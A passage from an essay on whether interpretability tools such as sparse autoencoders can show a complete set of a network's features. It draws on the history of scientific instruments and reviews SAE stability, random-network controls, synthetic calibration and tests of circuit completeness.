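Hacking stresses that nobody needed to know what the dense bodies were to have evidence that they were real, which is encouraging for anyone who finds a latent they can't interpret. He also mentions that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. Agreement between two methods is good evidence that a thing exists, but one method may fail to show it only because that method doesn't respond to it.

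Hacking's other main reason for trust is that scientists can intervene on what they see. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go through the wall, has a reason besides the image's appearance to believe in that part. The lettered grid provides a further check. Its makers draw it large in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Someone who then reads the same letters on the speck of metal knows the image is right because they know what the makers put there.

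Hacking was arguing partly against Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science gives us reason to believe only in what people can perceive unaided. It follows, as Larraín (2024) summarises, that we can claim to see only images through a microscope. The grid makes this hard to accept, since it would be strange to believe in the grid while it is large and become agnostic as it shrinks. *Experience generalized*, a chapter on the role of experience in science, objects to Hacking for a different reason, arguing that he used the wrong standard. It holds that an observation gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing observed, which doesn't have to pass through human senses.

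Van Fraassen and Hacking disagree about whether to believe in the things an instrument shows. Even if Hacking is right, his tests apply only to dots that someone has already noticed, so the dispute matters less than it seems to when someone is compiling a complete list.

### The mesosome

The hardest case for Hacking's account is the mesosome, a part of the bacterial cell that biologists studied for years but that seems not to exist. To see inside a bacterium with an electron microscope, biologists usually had to preserve it with chemicals and then slice it very thin. From the 1950s they noticed folded membranes in some of these slices, and in 1960 Philip Fitz-James named the structure the mesosome.

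Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, gives a first-hand account of what followed. Woutera van Iterson, who headed his laboratory, thought the membranes might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in more complex cells. Antoinette Ryter's work led to a different proposal. Mesosomes often touched the cell's DNA, so they might have attached it to the cell membrane and then split in two, pulling the copies apart before the cell divided. This fitted an influential 1963 model in which the growing membrane separated the DNA, so biologists now had a proposed function for the mesosome as well as images of it.

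Around 1967 Nanninga began to use freeze-fracturing, in which he froze living bacteria, cracked them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface, all without chemical fixation. He eventually concluded that these cells had no mesosomes. When he fixed bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Only the fixation step differed, which suggested that the fixative was responsible. At conferences he met disbelief and "sometimes outspoken hostility", and he toned down the last sentence of his 1971 paper to a warning that "some care is needed". Biologists now generally accept that mesosomes are artefacts, although *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) reports similar structures in bacteria damaged by an antibacterial compound. The micrographs may therefore have shown real membrane damage that biologists mistook for a working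 part of the cell.

Nicolas Rasmussen used the episode against the idea that agreement between methods is a test of reality. According to Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994), he argued that microscopists prepared specimens by a variety of techniques, for 15 years took the results as evidence for mesosomes, and only then decided that the techniques had produced the mesosomes. Culp replies that agreement was a good test and that the case, properly examined, shows it working. In *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* (1999), Allchin sides with her, saying that converging evidence persuaded microscopists to give up the mesosome. In *Mesosomes* (1999), Hudson doubts that agreement persuaded them. He thinks they based their conclusion on which experimental processes they had grounds to consider reliable.

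Rasmussen is right that a count of agreeing techniques can mislead. Hacking's argument depends on techniques that would not share an error, and ten techniques that all begin by fixing the cell give little protection against an error caused by fixing. The shared step is much easier to identify in hindsight. George Palade also worried about artefacts when he noticed small particles in cells in the 1950s. According to *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade*, he confirmed them with two different fixatives. The particles were real and turned out to be ribosomes, but his check would not have caught an artefact that both fixatives produced.

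### Moseley and the missing elements

In 1913 Henry Moseley, a physicist in Manchester, began to measure the X-rays that different elements emit when electrons strike them. He mounted samples on a small truck inside an evacuated tube and pulled each in turn into the electron beam. The X-rays passed through a slit and hit a crystal, which reflects a given wavelength only at particular angles, and a photographic plate recorded the angle. Each element in his first series produced two lines. Moseley (1913) found a simple rule for the frequency ν of the stronger one:

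ν = ¾ν₀(N − 1)²

Here ν₀ is a constant already known from the spectrum of hydrogen, and N is the element's place in the periodic table, so we can calculate N from a measured frequency. Moseley's published figures for eight neighbouring metals give the following values.

| Element | N calculated from the X-ray line | Place in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 20.00 | 20 |
| (Scandium, not measured) | – | 21 |
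| Titanium | 21.99 | 22 |
| Vanadium | 22.96 | 23 |
| Chromium | 23.98 | 24 |
| Manganese | 24.99 | 25 |
| Iron | 25.99 | 26 |
| Cobalt | 27.00 | 27 |
| Nickel | 28.04 | 28 |

The value rises by two instead of one from calcium to titanium. Moseley had no scandium to test, but the jump would have shown that one element belonged between them even if nobody had heard of scandium. Chemists had used atomic weights to order the elements, but these put cobalt and nickel in the wrong order. They also can't reliably reveal gaps, because they rise by uneven amounts and a large step between two neighbours may or may not mean that an element is missing.

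By 1914 Moseley had measured more than thirty further elements and found a similar rule for a second family of lines. He concluded that "three, and only three" more elements were likely to exist between aluminium and gold, in places 43, 61 and 75. He argued that the regularity would have disappeared if he had left the wrong number of places. He also assumed that two different stable elements were unlikely to share a number.

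Moseley got the total wrong because he relied on the list of elements that chemists believed they already had. His lines for erbium and tantalum gave values of 68 and 73, which correctly left four places between them. He filled these with ytterbium, lutetium and two kinds of thulium, because another chemist claimed to have split thulium in two. In fact, there is only one thulium. As Egdell and colleagues describe, Moseley corrected his chart by hand after obtaining better samples, and that opened a fourth gap, at 72.

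The series could also rule out claimed discoveries. The chemist Georges Urbain believed he had isolated a new element, celtium, and in 1914 he brought a sample to Oxford as a candidate for element 72. Moseley examined its X-ray lines and found only a mixture of known elements. Coster and Hevesy discovered element 72, hafnium, in zirconium minerals in 1923, after theoretical work suggested it would resemble zirconium.

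Moseley expected the missing elements to be easy to find, since he could predict their X-ray lines. Rhenium, number 75, was found in 1925. But 43 and 61 are unstable and barely occur in nature, and physicists first identified element 43 in 1937, in molybdenum bombarded in a particle accelerator. Meanwhile, other scientists had announced both elements based on X-ray lines too faint to be reliable, or on tables of frequencies with no supporting data. Knowing exactly where a line should appear probably makes it easier to think you see it.

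### What made the count possible

Moseley could count elements he had never seen because every element has a value of N, the values are whole numbers, and he had measured enough of them to fix the scale. He insisted that the X-ray evidence established this without any theory of the atom. That seems right for the regularity itself, but it helps to have a reason why no element has an N of 42.5. His explanation was that N is the electric charge on the nucleus, which comes in whole units.

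His claim also covered only the stable elements between aluminium and gold. Atoms of one element can differ in weight and still emit practically the same X-rays. These variants, called isotopes, share a place in the series, so a list that was complete when matter was divided by element could still leave out most kinds of atom.

In 1674, Leeuwenhoek had no comparable theory that set a minimum size for living things or specified how many kinds there could be, so a lack of further discoveries would have been little evidence that none remained. Röntgen's contemporaries had no list of possible kinds of radiation that showed one was missing. Interpretability researchers also have no numbering of features that would reveal a gap.

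### How much the examples can prove

Collecting more surprises wouldn't show that new instruments nearly always reveal something unsuspected, because people retell these stories for being surprising. Few people write the history of a survey that found what everyone expected, or of a new microscope that gave slightly sharper pictures of familiar cells. Five great surprises would be impressive from ten instruments but negligible from five hundred, and the famous cases can't tell us how many instruments there were. A fair sample would have to include instruments chosen without regard to what they found.

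Moseley's case has the same defect. It is memorable because the claim of near-completeness held up, and a fair sample would also include people who wrongly announced that their field was nearly finished.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because whether a survey counts as uneventful depends on when it is judged. Someone who reviewed the microscope's record in 1850 would have seen an early burst of discovery followed by well over a century of little, and might reasonably have concluded that it had nothing more to reveal. Some of today's uneventful surveys may also look different once someone finds a technique that helps as dyes helped microscopy. I don't think anyone can get a trustworthy rate of surprises from the famous cases, which overstate it, or from the uneventful ones, which may understate it.

 

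The cases are better evidence about what an investigator needs before claiming to have found everything. The chance of a surprise depended heavily on whether anything limited what could exist. Someone in 1914 who reasoned from the discovery of microbes would have predicted many unexpected stable elements between aluminium and gold, but none has appeared outside the places in Moseley's series. Yet Moseley could draw up that series only because Röntgen had discovered X-rays, which nobody was looking for, less than twenty years before.

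Bacteriologists had no series like Moseley's, but they still discovered that their plates were missing most of the bacteria. They also counted cells under a microscope, where bacteria are visible whether or not they grow on a plate. The difference between the two counts gave them a rough estimate of how many bacteria the plates missed, long before anyone could describe the missing organisms. The comparison could not have revealed bacteria that both methods missed.

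## How do interpretability tools differ from physical instruments?

Biologists argued for years over the mesosome because they could examine the inside of a cell only through imperfect preparations. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a neural network can read its weights and activations exactly, because they are numbers in a computer's memory. The difficulty comes when a tool such as an SAE turns those numbers into a list of features.

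### Exact access

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability a "strange science" because it studies mathematical functions by observation and experiment, as if they were natural objects. According to the paper, other scientists work with imprecise measurements, while interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly, reproduce experiments perfectly, and intervene anywhere in the network. It compares them to physicists who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

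A researcher can run a neural network on a sentence, change one number in the twelfth layer, run it again, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A biologist who slices a cell destroys it, and the next cell will be slightly different. Repeated runs of a network can differ in the last decimal places, because processors that add many numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, but this error is very small by the standards of microscopy. A more serious limit is that many developers don't release their models' weights, so outsiders can't do these experiments on those models.

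Every quantity that affects a neural network's output appears somewhere in the calculation, and the computer can print it. Physical instruments detect only what they respond to. Eyes have the same limit, so people looked at the sky for thousands of years without knowing that it was full of radio waves.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an opinion piece from a company that builds interpretability tools, argues from this that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have come to understand remarkably well despite indirect and imperfect measurements. It describes whatever happens inside a model as "fully observable if we just knew how to look". Exact access does remove the worry that some property of the network never reaches the detector, but a researcher can have every number and still not know how to recognise the feature in them. *A Mathematical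 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts this, saying that people know essentially everything about how a network's arithmetic is carried out but much less about the algorithm it implements. In its view, features are usually neither neurons nor weights, and researchers have to posit them much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

### What an SAE adds to the data

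A telescope shows a crater on the Moon mainly because light from the crater passed through its lenses. The lenses bend light the same way wherever the telescope points, so anyone can check them by looking at a distant church tower and then walking over to compare.

Like a physical instrument's reading, the values that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes for a sentence depend on what it measures, in this case the network's activation. But a physical instrument can be made first and checked on something else, whereas training fits an SAE's dictionary of directions to activations from the same network it will describe. A direction enters the dictionary because it helped lower the training loss, whether or not the network uses it.

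The features an interpretability tool finds can depend heavily on the procedure it uses. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has the activation (1, 1) when the input is a picture of a blue square. This could be the sum of two perpendicular features, one for blue at (1, 0) and one for square at (0, 1), each with a value of 1. It could also be a single "blue square" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41. Both readings reconstruct the activation perfectly, so measuring it more precisely would not help us choose between them.

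Other inputs help a little. Suppose a blue circle gives (1, 0) and a red square gives (0, 1). If the dictionary has room for two directions, the perpendicular pair reconstructs all three activations exactly with the smallest penalty. If it has room for a third, the SAE can lower its penalty by adding the diagonal, because one latent at 1.41 is penalized less than two latents at 1 each. The experimenter has changed the answer from two features to three just by choosing a larger dictionary.

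*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

Whether "blue square" should be listed as a feature depends on the rest of the network. Two features, "blue" and "square", are enough if later layers respond to blue things of any shape and to squares of any colour. But if some later neuron responds only to blue squares, the network also uses the combination as a feature. An ordinary SAE is trained without the later weights, which contain this information.

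### Training the same SAE twice

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If SAEs simply revealed a fixed set of features, SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents to make the matched directions as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama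 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but some were intelligible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE in the comparison had nothing like it. Someone who had trained only that other SAE would have had no sign that the latent was missing.

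Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design described earlier than with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest values for each input and set the rest to zero. They also found more overlap after longer training and less with larger dictionaries. The last finding suggests that making the dictionary bigger may not lead to a complete list of features.

The overlap can't be used to estimate the total number of features if the two SAEs have divided the same part of activation space differently, which they may have. Ecologists make this kind of estimate for fish by marking one catch, releasing it, and measuring what fraction of a second catch is marked. Two catches of 32,768 with 42% in common would suggest a population of about 78,000. This method assumes that the units being counted stay the same between catches, as fish do. If the SAEs' units differ, the orphans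 are not extra features, and the estimate is meaningless.

There is now fairly good evidence that this happens. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. (This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because they compared only decoder directions, on a different model with a smaller dictionary.) The unstable latents differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same limited region of activation space, just as two surveyors who draw their axes at different angles record different coordinates for the same field.

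Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the unstable latents matter by deleting randomly chosen stable or unstable latents from the SAE's reconstruction. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Automatic explanations mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

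Most of what contributes to ordinary predictions seems to be in the stable part, which makes the disagreement between seeds less alarming. This is less reassuring for safety, because the measurements are averages over ordinary text. A rarely active feature could have a small average effect and still determine what the model does in the few cases where it appears.

### Changing the size and the design

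Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one to test whether the larger SAEs contained anything new. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if it supplies missing information, but worsens it if it duplicates what the smaller SAE already has, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice.

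Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind tended to improve the smallest SAE's reconstruction, so that SAE had missed some information entirely.

Other latents in the larger SAEs were combinations of ones that a smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues decomposed latents by training a second SAE on the dictionary of a 49,152-latent SAE, treating each of its directions as an activation. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Such parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the decomposition is far from complete, but it shows that many latents in a large dictionary are not basic units. Growth in the number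 of latents is therefore a poor measure of progress, because only some of the new latents capture something the smaller SAE missed, while others combine latents it already had.

An SAE's design, as well as its size, limits which features it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically what each of three popular designs can isolate. In a ReLU SAE, the activations that turn on a given latent all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each latent. Suppose a network represents size by length along one direction, with small things near the start, medium ones in the middle and large ones at the end. No single flat boundary separates the medium things from both the small and the large ones.

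TopK SAEs have more flexible boundaries, because whether one latent is active depends on the values of the rest. They can isolate some concepts that no flat boundary would separate, provided the concepts lie at different angles. But they use the same number of latents for every input, so they work best when every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues report that, on artificial data and on activations from real models, SAEs systematically missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions behind their design. They built a new SAE that allowed for concepts that no flat boundary would separate and for concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed.

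Interpretability methods don't even have to assume that a concept is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that assume this with methods that treat concepts as points and describe each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks. In the second kind, the blue square's (1, 1) might be a landmark.

An SAE can isolate only certain shapes, much as a polarising microscope shows only structures that affect polarisation. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over microscopists, which is that they can work out from mathematics alone which shapes an SAE can't isolate. But to choose a design that would miss nothing, they would already have to know how the network stores everything, which is what they were using the SAE to find out.

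### Networks that have learned nothing

An instrument should give a different result when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this for SAEs by training them on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They drew 100 latents from each SAE. A second language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages in which it was active, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted words had activated the latent.

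The explanations often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model with each word's representation replaced by a new random vector every time the word occurred. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect some kinds of nonsense.

Patterns in the text explain the scores for random networks. A network with random weights still turns the word "papers" into roughly the same pattern each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "papers", and one did. That latent doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they looked beyond the scores. In trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. In random networks, they were mostly active on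 only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture learned features in trained networks, but that a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds the same problem in many methods. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. The paper reproduces the mistake using 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of BERT, a Google language model, with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in the model's layers correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also had some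 success at predicting whether a review was positive.

At the 5% level, about one in twenty unrelated directions will pass by chance, and a standard statistical correction deals with that. According to the paper, a more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, which no correction can fix. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The two readings of (1, 1) are an example, and collecting more sentences doesn't help if every sentence fits both.

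Still, random networks make a much better control than most sciences have. Astronomers can't observe the same stars under scrambled physics, but an interpretability researcher can quickly scramble a whole network or a single layer. Scrambling everything except the word representations, for instance, shows how much of a result was already present in the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. If researchers ran such tests routinely, they could rule out many false discoveries with little effort. The tests would not reveal features that the method had missed, because a method that finds nothing in a random network may also find very little in a trained one.

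### Calibration on known answers

The lettered grid was a useful test for microscopists because its makers knew what was on it. Interpretability researchers can create a similar test by inventing the features a method should find, and the results so far have been discouraging.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time. Each activation was a sum of feature directions, as SAEs assume. They trained four current SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found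 only 3.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6% of inputs and others in only three in a million. All four designs now accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This shows, at least on artificial data, that a dictionary can reproduce activations reasonably well while missing most of the features that produced them, especially the rare ones.

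SAEs do better on easier tests. Heap and colleagues used 512 features in 256 dimensions, which is two features per dimension instead of 32, and with a well-chosen penalty their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. A good calibration score therefore holds only for conditions like the test's, and nobody knows how many features per dimension a large language model has.

A telescope that works on a church tower will probably work on the Moon, because light from both obeys the same optics. No comparable law says that a real model's features behave like the artificial ones used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are randomly chosen directions that turn on and off independently. Researchers could get closer to a real model by writing a network's weights by hand, so that they know its whole computation in advance, but a hand-designed network is likely to be tidier than a trained one.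 For now, failures in tests on artificial data are probably more informative than successes. The data suited the SAEs' assumptions, so a tool that misses most of the features there needs some special reason for confidence elsewhere. Real features may be easier to find in some ways, for instance because they come in related groups, but researchers would have to show this.

Models trained on scientific data allow a different check. Goodfire reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Biologists know the tree from other evidence, so they can tell whether the result is right. This check works well for confirming what a method has found but badly for counting what it has missed, because when a method fails to find some piece of biology, the network may not use it.

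### Agreement between unlike methods

Hacking's test of whether physically different instruments give the same result could also apply to interpretability methods. A feature would deserve more confidence if several very different methods found it.

It is hard to find methods that differ enough. Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all compared SAEs with other SAEs. These share a loss function, a way of adding directions together, and often the same training text, much as different techniques for preparing bacteria for microscopy often shared a fixative. A latent that reappears in 95 runs could still be a product of the sparsity penalty, even though it isn't an accident of the random seed. In the blue square example, the penalty would favor learning the diagonal in every sufficiently large SAE.

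For physical instruments, independence partly means collecting separate data. Interpretability researchers can all read the same exact numbers from a network, so the independence of two methods depends only on whether they would make the same mistake in interpreting those numbers. A more promising comparison would be between an SAE, which divides up activations, and a method that divides up the weights, such as linear parameter decomposition, which Goodfire mentions as a technique in development. If both kinds of method found the same features, the SAE's penalty would be unlikely to explain the result.

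Disagreement between methods would be harder to interpret, because Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest that two sound methods may each respond to features the other can't isolate. As with the two counts of bacteria, anything both methods missed would go undetected.

### Causal tests

Interfering with the specimen is the check on physical instruments that carries over best to interpretability tools, because a researcher can set one latent to zero, leave the others unchanged, and see exactly what the model does next.

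Passing such a test may not mean much. Korznikov and colleagues made SAEs that were partly random, for example by fixing their directions at random and training only the rest, and tried them on two real language models. One test measured how well changing an SAE's latents could produce a precise, targeted edit to the model's behavior. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. If the test rewarded SAEs for finding the network's own features, the trained ones should have scored much higher. The partly random SAEs also came close on how well a language model could explain their latents, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained ones.

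Some of these baselines were only partly random. In one kind, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point during training (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ordinary training still allows much more freedom, and the test should have distinguished its results from this baseline's.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which altering part of an activation triggered a different pathway, so the altered part seemed responsible for something it doesn't normally do. It also cites causal methods that produced explanations of random networks. The paper recommends using a wider range of interventions, chosen so that rival explanations predict different results for them.

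In the blue square example, setting the "blue square" latent to zero changes the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The network then stops responding as if it had been shown something blue or something square. Both the "blue square" label and the two-feature reading predict this, so the test doesn't distinguish them. A better test removes only the part along (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1). If the network then treats the picture as a square of some other colour, it handles colour and shape separately.

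To run that test, a researcher has to suspect that "blue square" divides into blue and square. This is easy with familiar concepts and much harder with a latent that nobody understands. In two dimensions, the researcher could avoid guessing by testing the removal of every direction in one-degree steps. A layer with thousands of dimensions has far too many directions for that, so the researcher still has to choose which ones to try.

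## How do researchers test whether a mechanistic explanation is complete?

A layer has too many directions to test one at a time, but researchers can test a whole explanation by checking whether the parts it lists are enough to produce the behaviour. Biologists have long needed to test explanations of cells in the same way, and philosophers of biology have examined what such a test can establish.

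### Sketches and full accounts in biology

A mechanistic explanation in biology describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce something such as a heartbeat. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes a full account of a mechanism from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps. Scientists often cover the gaps with words such as "activates" or "encodes", which mean that one thing affects another but don't explain how. For example, "The network represents the text as French and therefore answers in French" is a sketch because it doesn't explain how the representation leads to an answer in French.

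Scientists can fill every gap they notice in an explanation and still leave out a part they never suspected. Baetu (2015) points out in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* that philosophers required a satisfactory explanation to include all the relevant parts of a mechanism, but did not specify how to demonstrate this. Intervening on one part at a time is not enough to show that no parts are missing. If removing a protein stops a cell from responding to a signal, the protein matters, but the result would be the same whether the response also depended on two other proteins or on twenty.

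In Baetu's own test, biologists write equations for the known parts, simulate them on a computer, and compare the results with measurements from real cells. If the results match, the known parts are enough to build a mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Otherwise, something is missing or wrong, though biologists may not know what.

His example is NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes when a cell detects signs of infection or injury. In a resting cell, inhibitor proteins keep NF-κB out of the nucleus. When a signal arrives, the cell destroys the inhibitors and NF-κB enters the nucleus. One of the genes it switches on makes more of an inhibitor called IκBα, which shuts NF-κB off again. This loop seems to explain why the response ends.

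In 2002, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote equations for the mechanism by which NF-κB switches on its own inhibitor, IκBα. With IκBα as the only inhibitor, the simulated NF-κB kept moving in and out of the nucleus. In ordinary cells, these oscillations die down and the amount of NF-κB in the nucleus settles. The simulation reproduced this only when it also included two related inhibitors, IκBβ and IκBε, which biologists already knew existed. The verbal explanation, that NF-κB switches on its own inhibitor, could not show that a part was missing because it fits both endless oscillations and a steady level.

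A simulation can also match the data when its list of parts is incomplete. If biologists adjust the reaction rates until the curves match, the adjusted rates may make up for a missing part. A cell might also contain a backup protein that takes over only when another protein fails. A simulation without the backup would still match healthy cells perfectly, since the parts it includes are sufficient in those cells.

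### Why a complete explanation can leave things out

Craver and his co-author David Kaplan hold that a complete explanation must include the details relevant to the phenomenon, and that other details don't improve it. For example, an explanation of the swings in the NF-κB system is no less complete if it leaves out the position of every water molecule in the cell. Some critics have taken mechanists such as Craver to hold that a complete explanation must describe everything about a mechanism, so that adding detail always improves it, but Craver and Kaplan reject this reading.

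Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, thinks completeness is the wrong standard for scientific models. A model that represented every property of its target would be a duplicate, no more useful for understanding than the original. Extra detail can also make a model worse by hiding the main factors or adding parameters whose uncertainties compound. She also doubts that scientists can rank models by completeness when the models use different variables. Her point about duplicates applies to neural networks, since a copy of a network's weights reproduces all of its behavior without explaining it.

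Mitchell would judge a model by its accuracy and by how well it serves a stated purpose. For Craver and Kaplan too, which details are relevant depends on what is being explained. On both views, completeness is easier to achieve for a narrow phenomenon than for a broad one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, warn against settling for explanations of narrow phenomena. They want AI researchers to study the functional organisation of a whole trained system, as biologists study organisms, because safety depends partly on how the system handles inputs that nobody has tried. One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers could explain the mistake after finding neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An explanation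 of how CLIP recognises unlabelled apples could have been complete without mentioning that the model also responds to written words.

### Three criteria for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues turned these ideas into formulas for neural networks. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

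The formulas use a measure of how well the network does the task. The network scores every candidate word before choosing one. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" and averaged the difference over many such sentences. F(M) is the average for the whole model M, and F(C) is the average when every head outside the circuit C has been ablated. C∖K is the circuit with a set of parts K removed.

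- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of its other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit should do the task about as well as the model, and it should still match the model when the same parts are removed from both. Each part should also affect how well the circuit does the task in at least some circumstances.

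Wang and colleagues justify the completeness criterion with a model in which either of two parts, A or B, can perform the task alone. Suppose the model scores 4 if at least one part is working and 0 if neither is. A researcher finds A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

| Parts removed from both | Score of the proposed circuit (A) | Score of the model (A and B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
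| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful (first row) but incomplete (second row), because without A the model still works and the circuit doesn't. If the researcher adds B to the circuit, it matches the model no matter which parts are removed. The larger circuit is also minimal. Removing A has no effect while B is present, but removing A after B lowers the score from 4 to 0. This is why the minimality formula considers other removals. If researchers removed one part at a time from the intact model, they would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

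GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

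The intact model's score was 3.56, and the final circuit came within 0.46 of it, which the paper describes as 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to test, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the two scores stayed close each time. They then used a search that built up a set of heads to remove, one at a time, to make the difference as large as possible. It found sets for which the scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

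They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two heads that work against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, so by their formula it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing heads at random or by whole classes quickly showed that it was less complete, so choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have favored the wrong one.

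Published circuits can contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to several circuits and finds that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Corrupting and restoring

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to catch backups by combining two kinds of experiment. In noising, researchers start with a normal run of the network and corrupt a component. In denoising, they start with a corrupted run and restore a component to its normal state.

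The example above, where either A or B is enough, is what the paper calls an OR gate. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings back the whole behaviour. In the paper's AND gate, the network needs both parts, so corrupting A destroys the behaviour and restoring A alone has no effect. In its ADDER gate, each part adds something to the score, so both experiments show a partial effect. Researchers who only corrupt components will therefore miss the members of an OR gate, and those who only restore components will miss the members of an AND gate.

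Corrupting and restoring components one at a time can still miss larger groups. Suppose any two of three components are enough to produce a behavior. Corrupting one has no effect because the other two still work, and if all three are corrupted, restoring one has no effect because one is not enough. To find such a group, researchers have to test components in pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group.

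### Causal scrubbing

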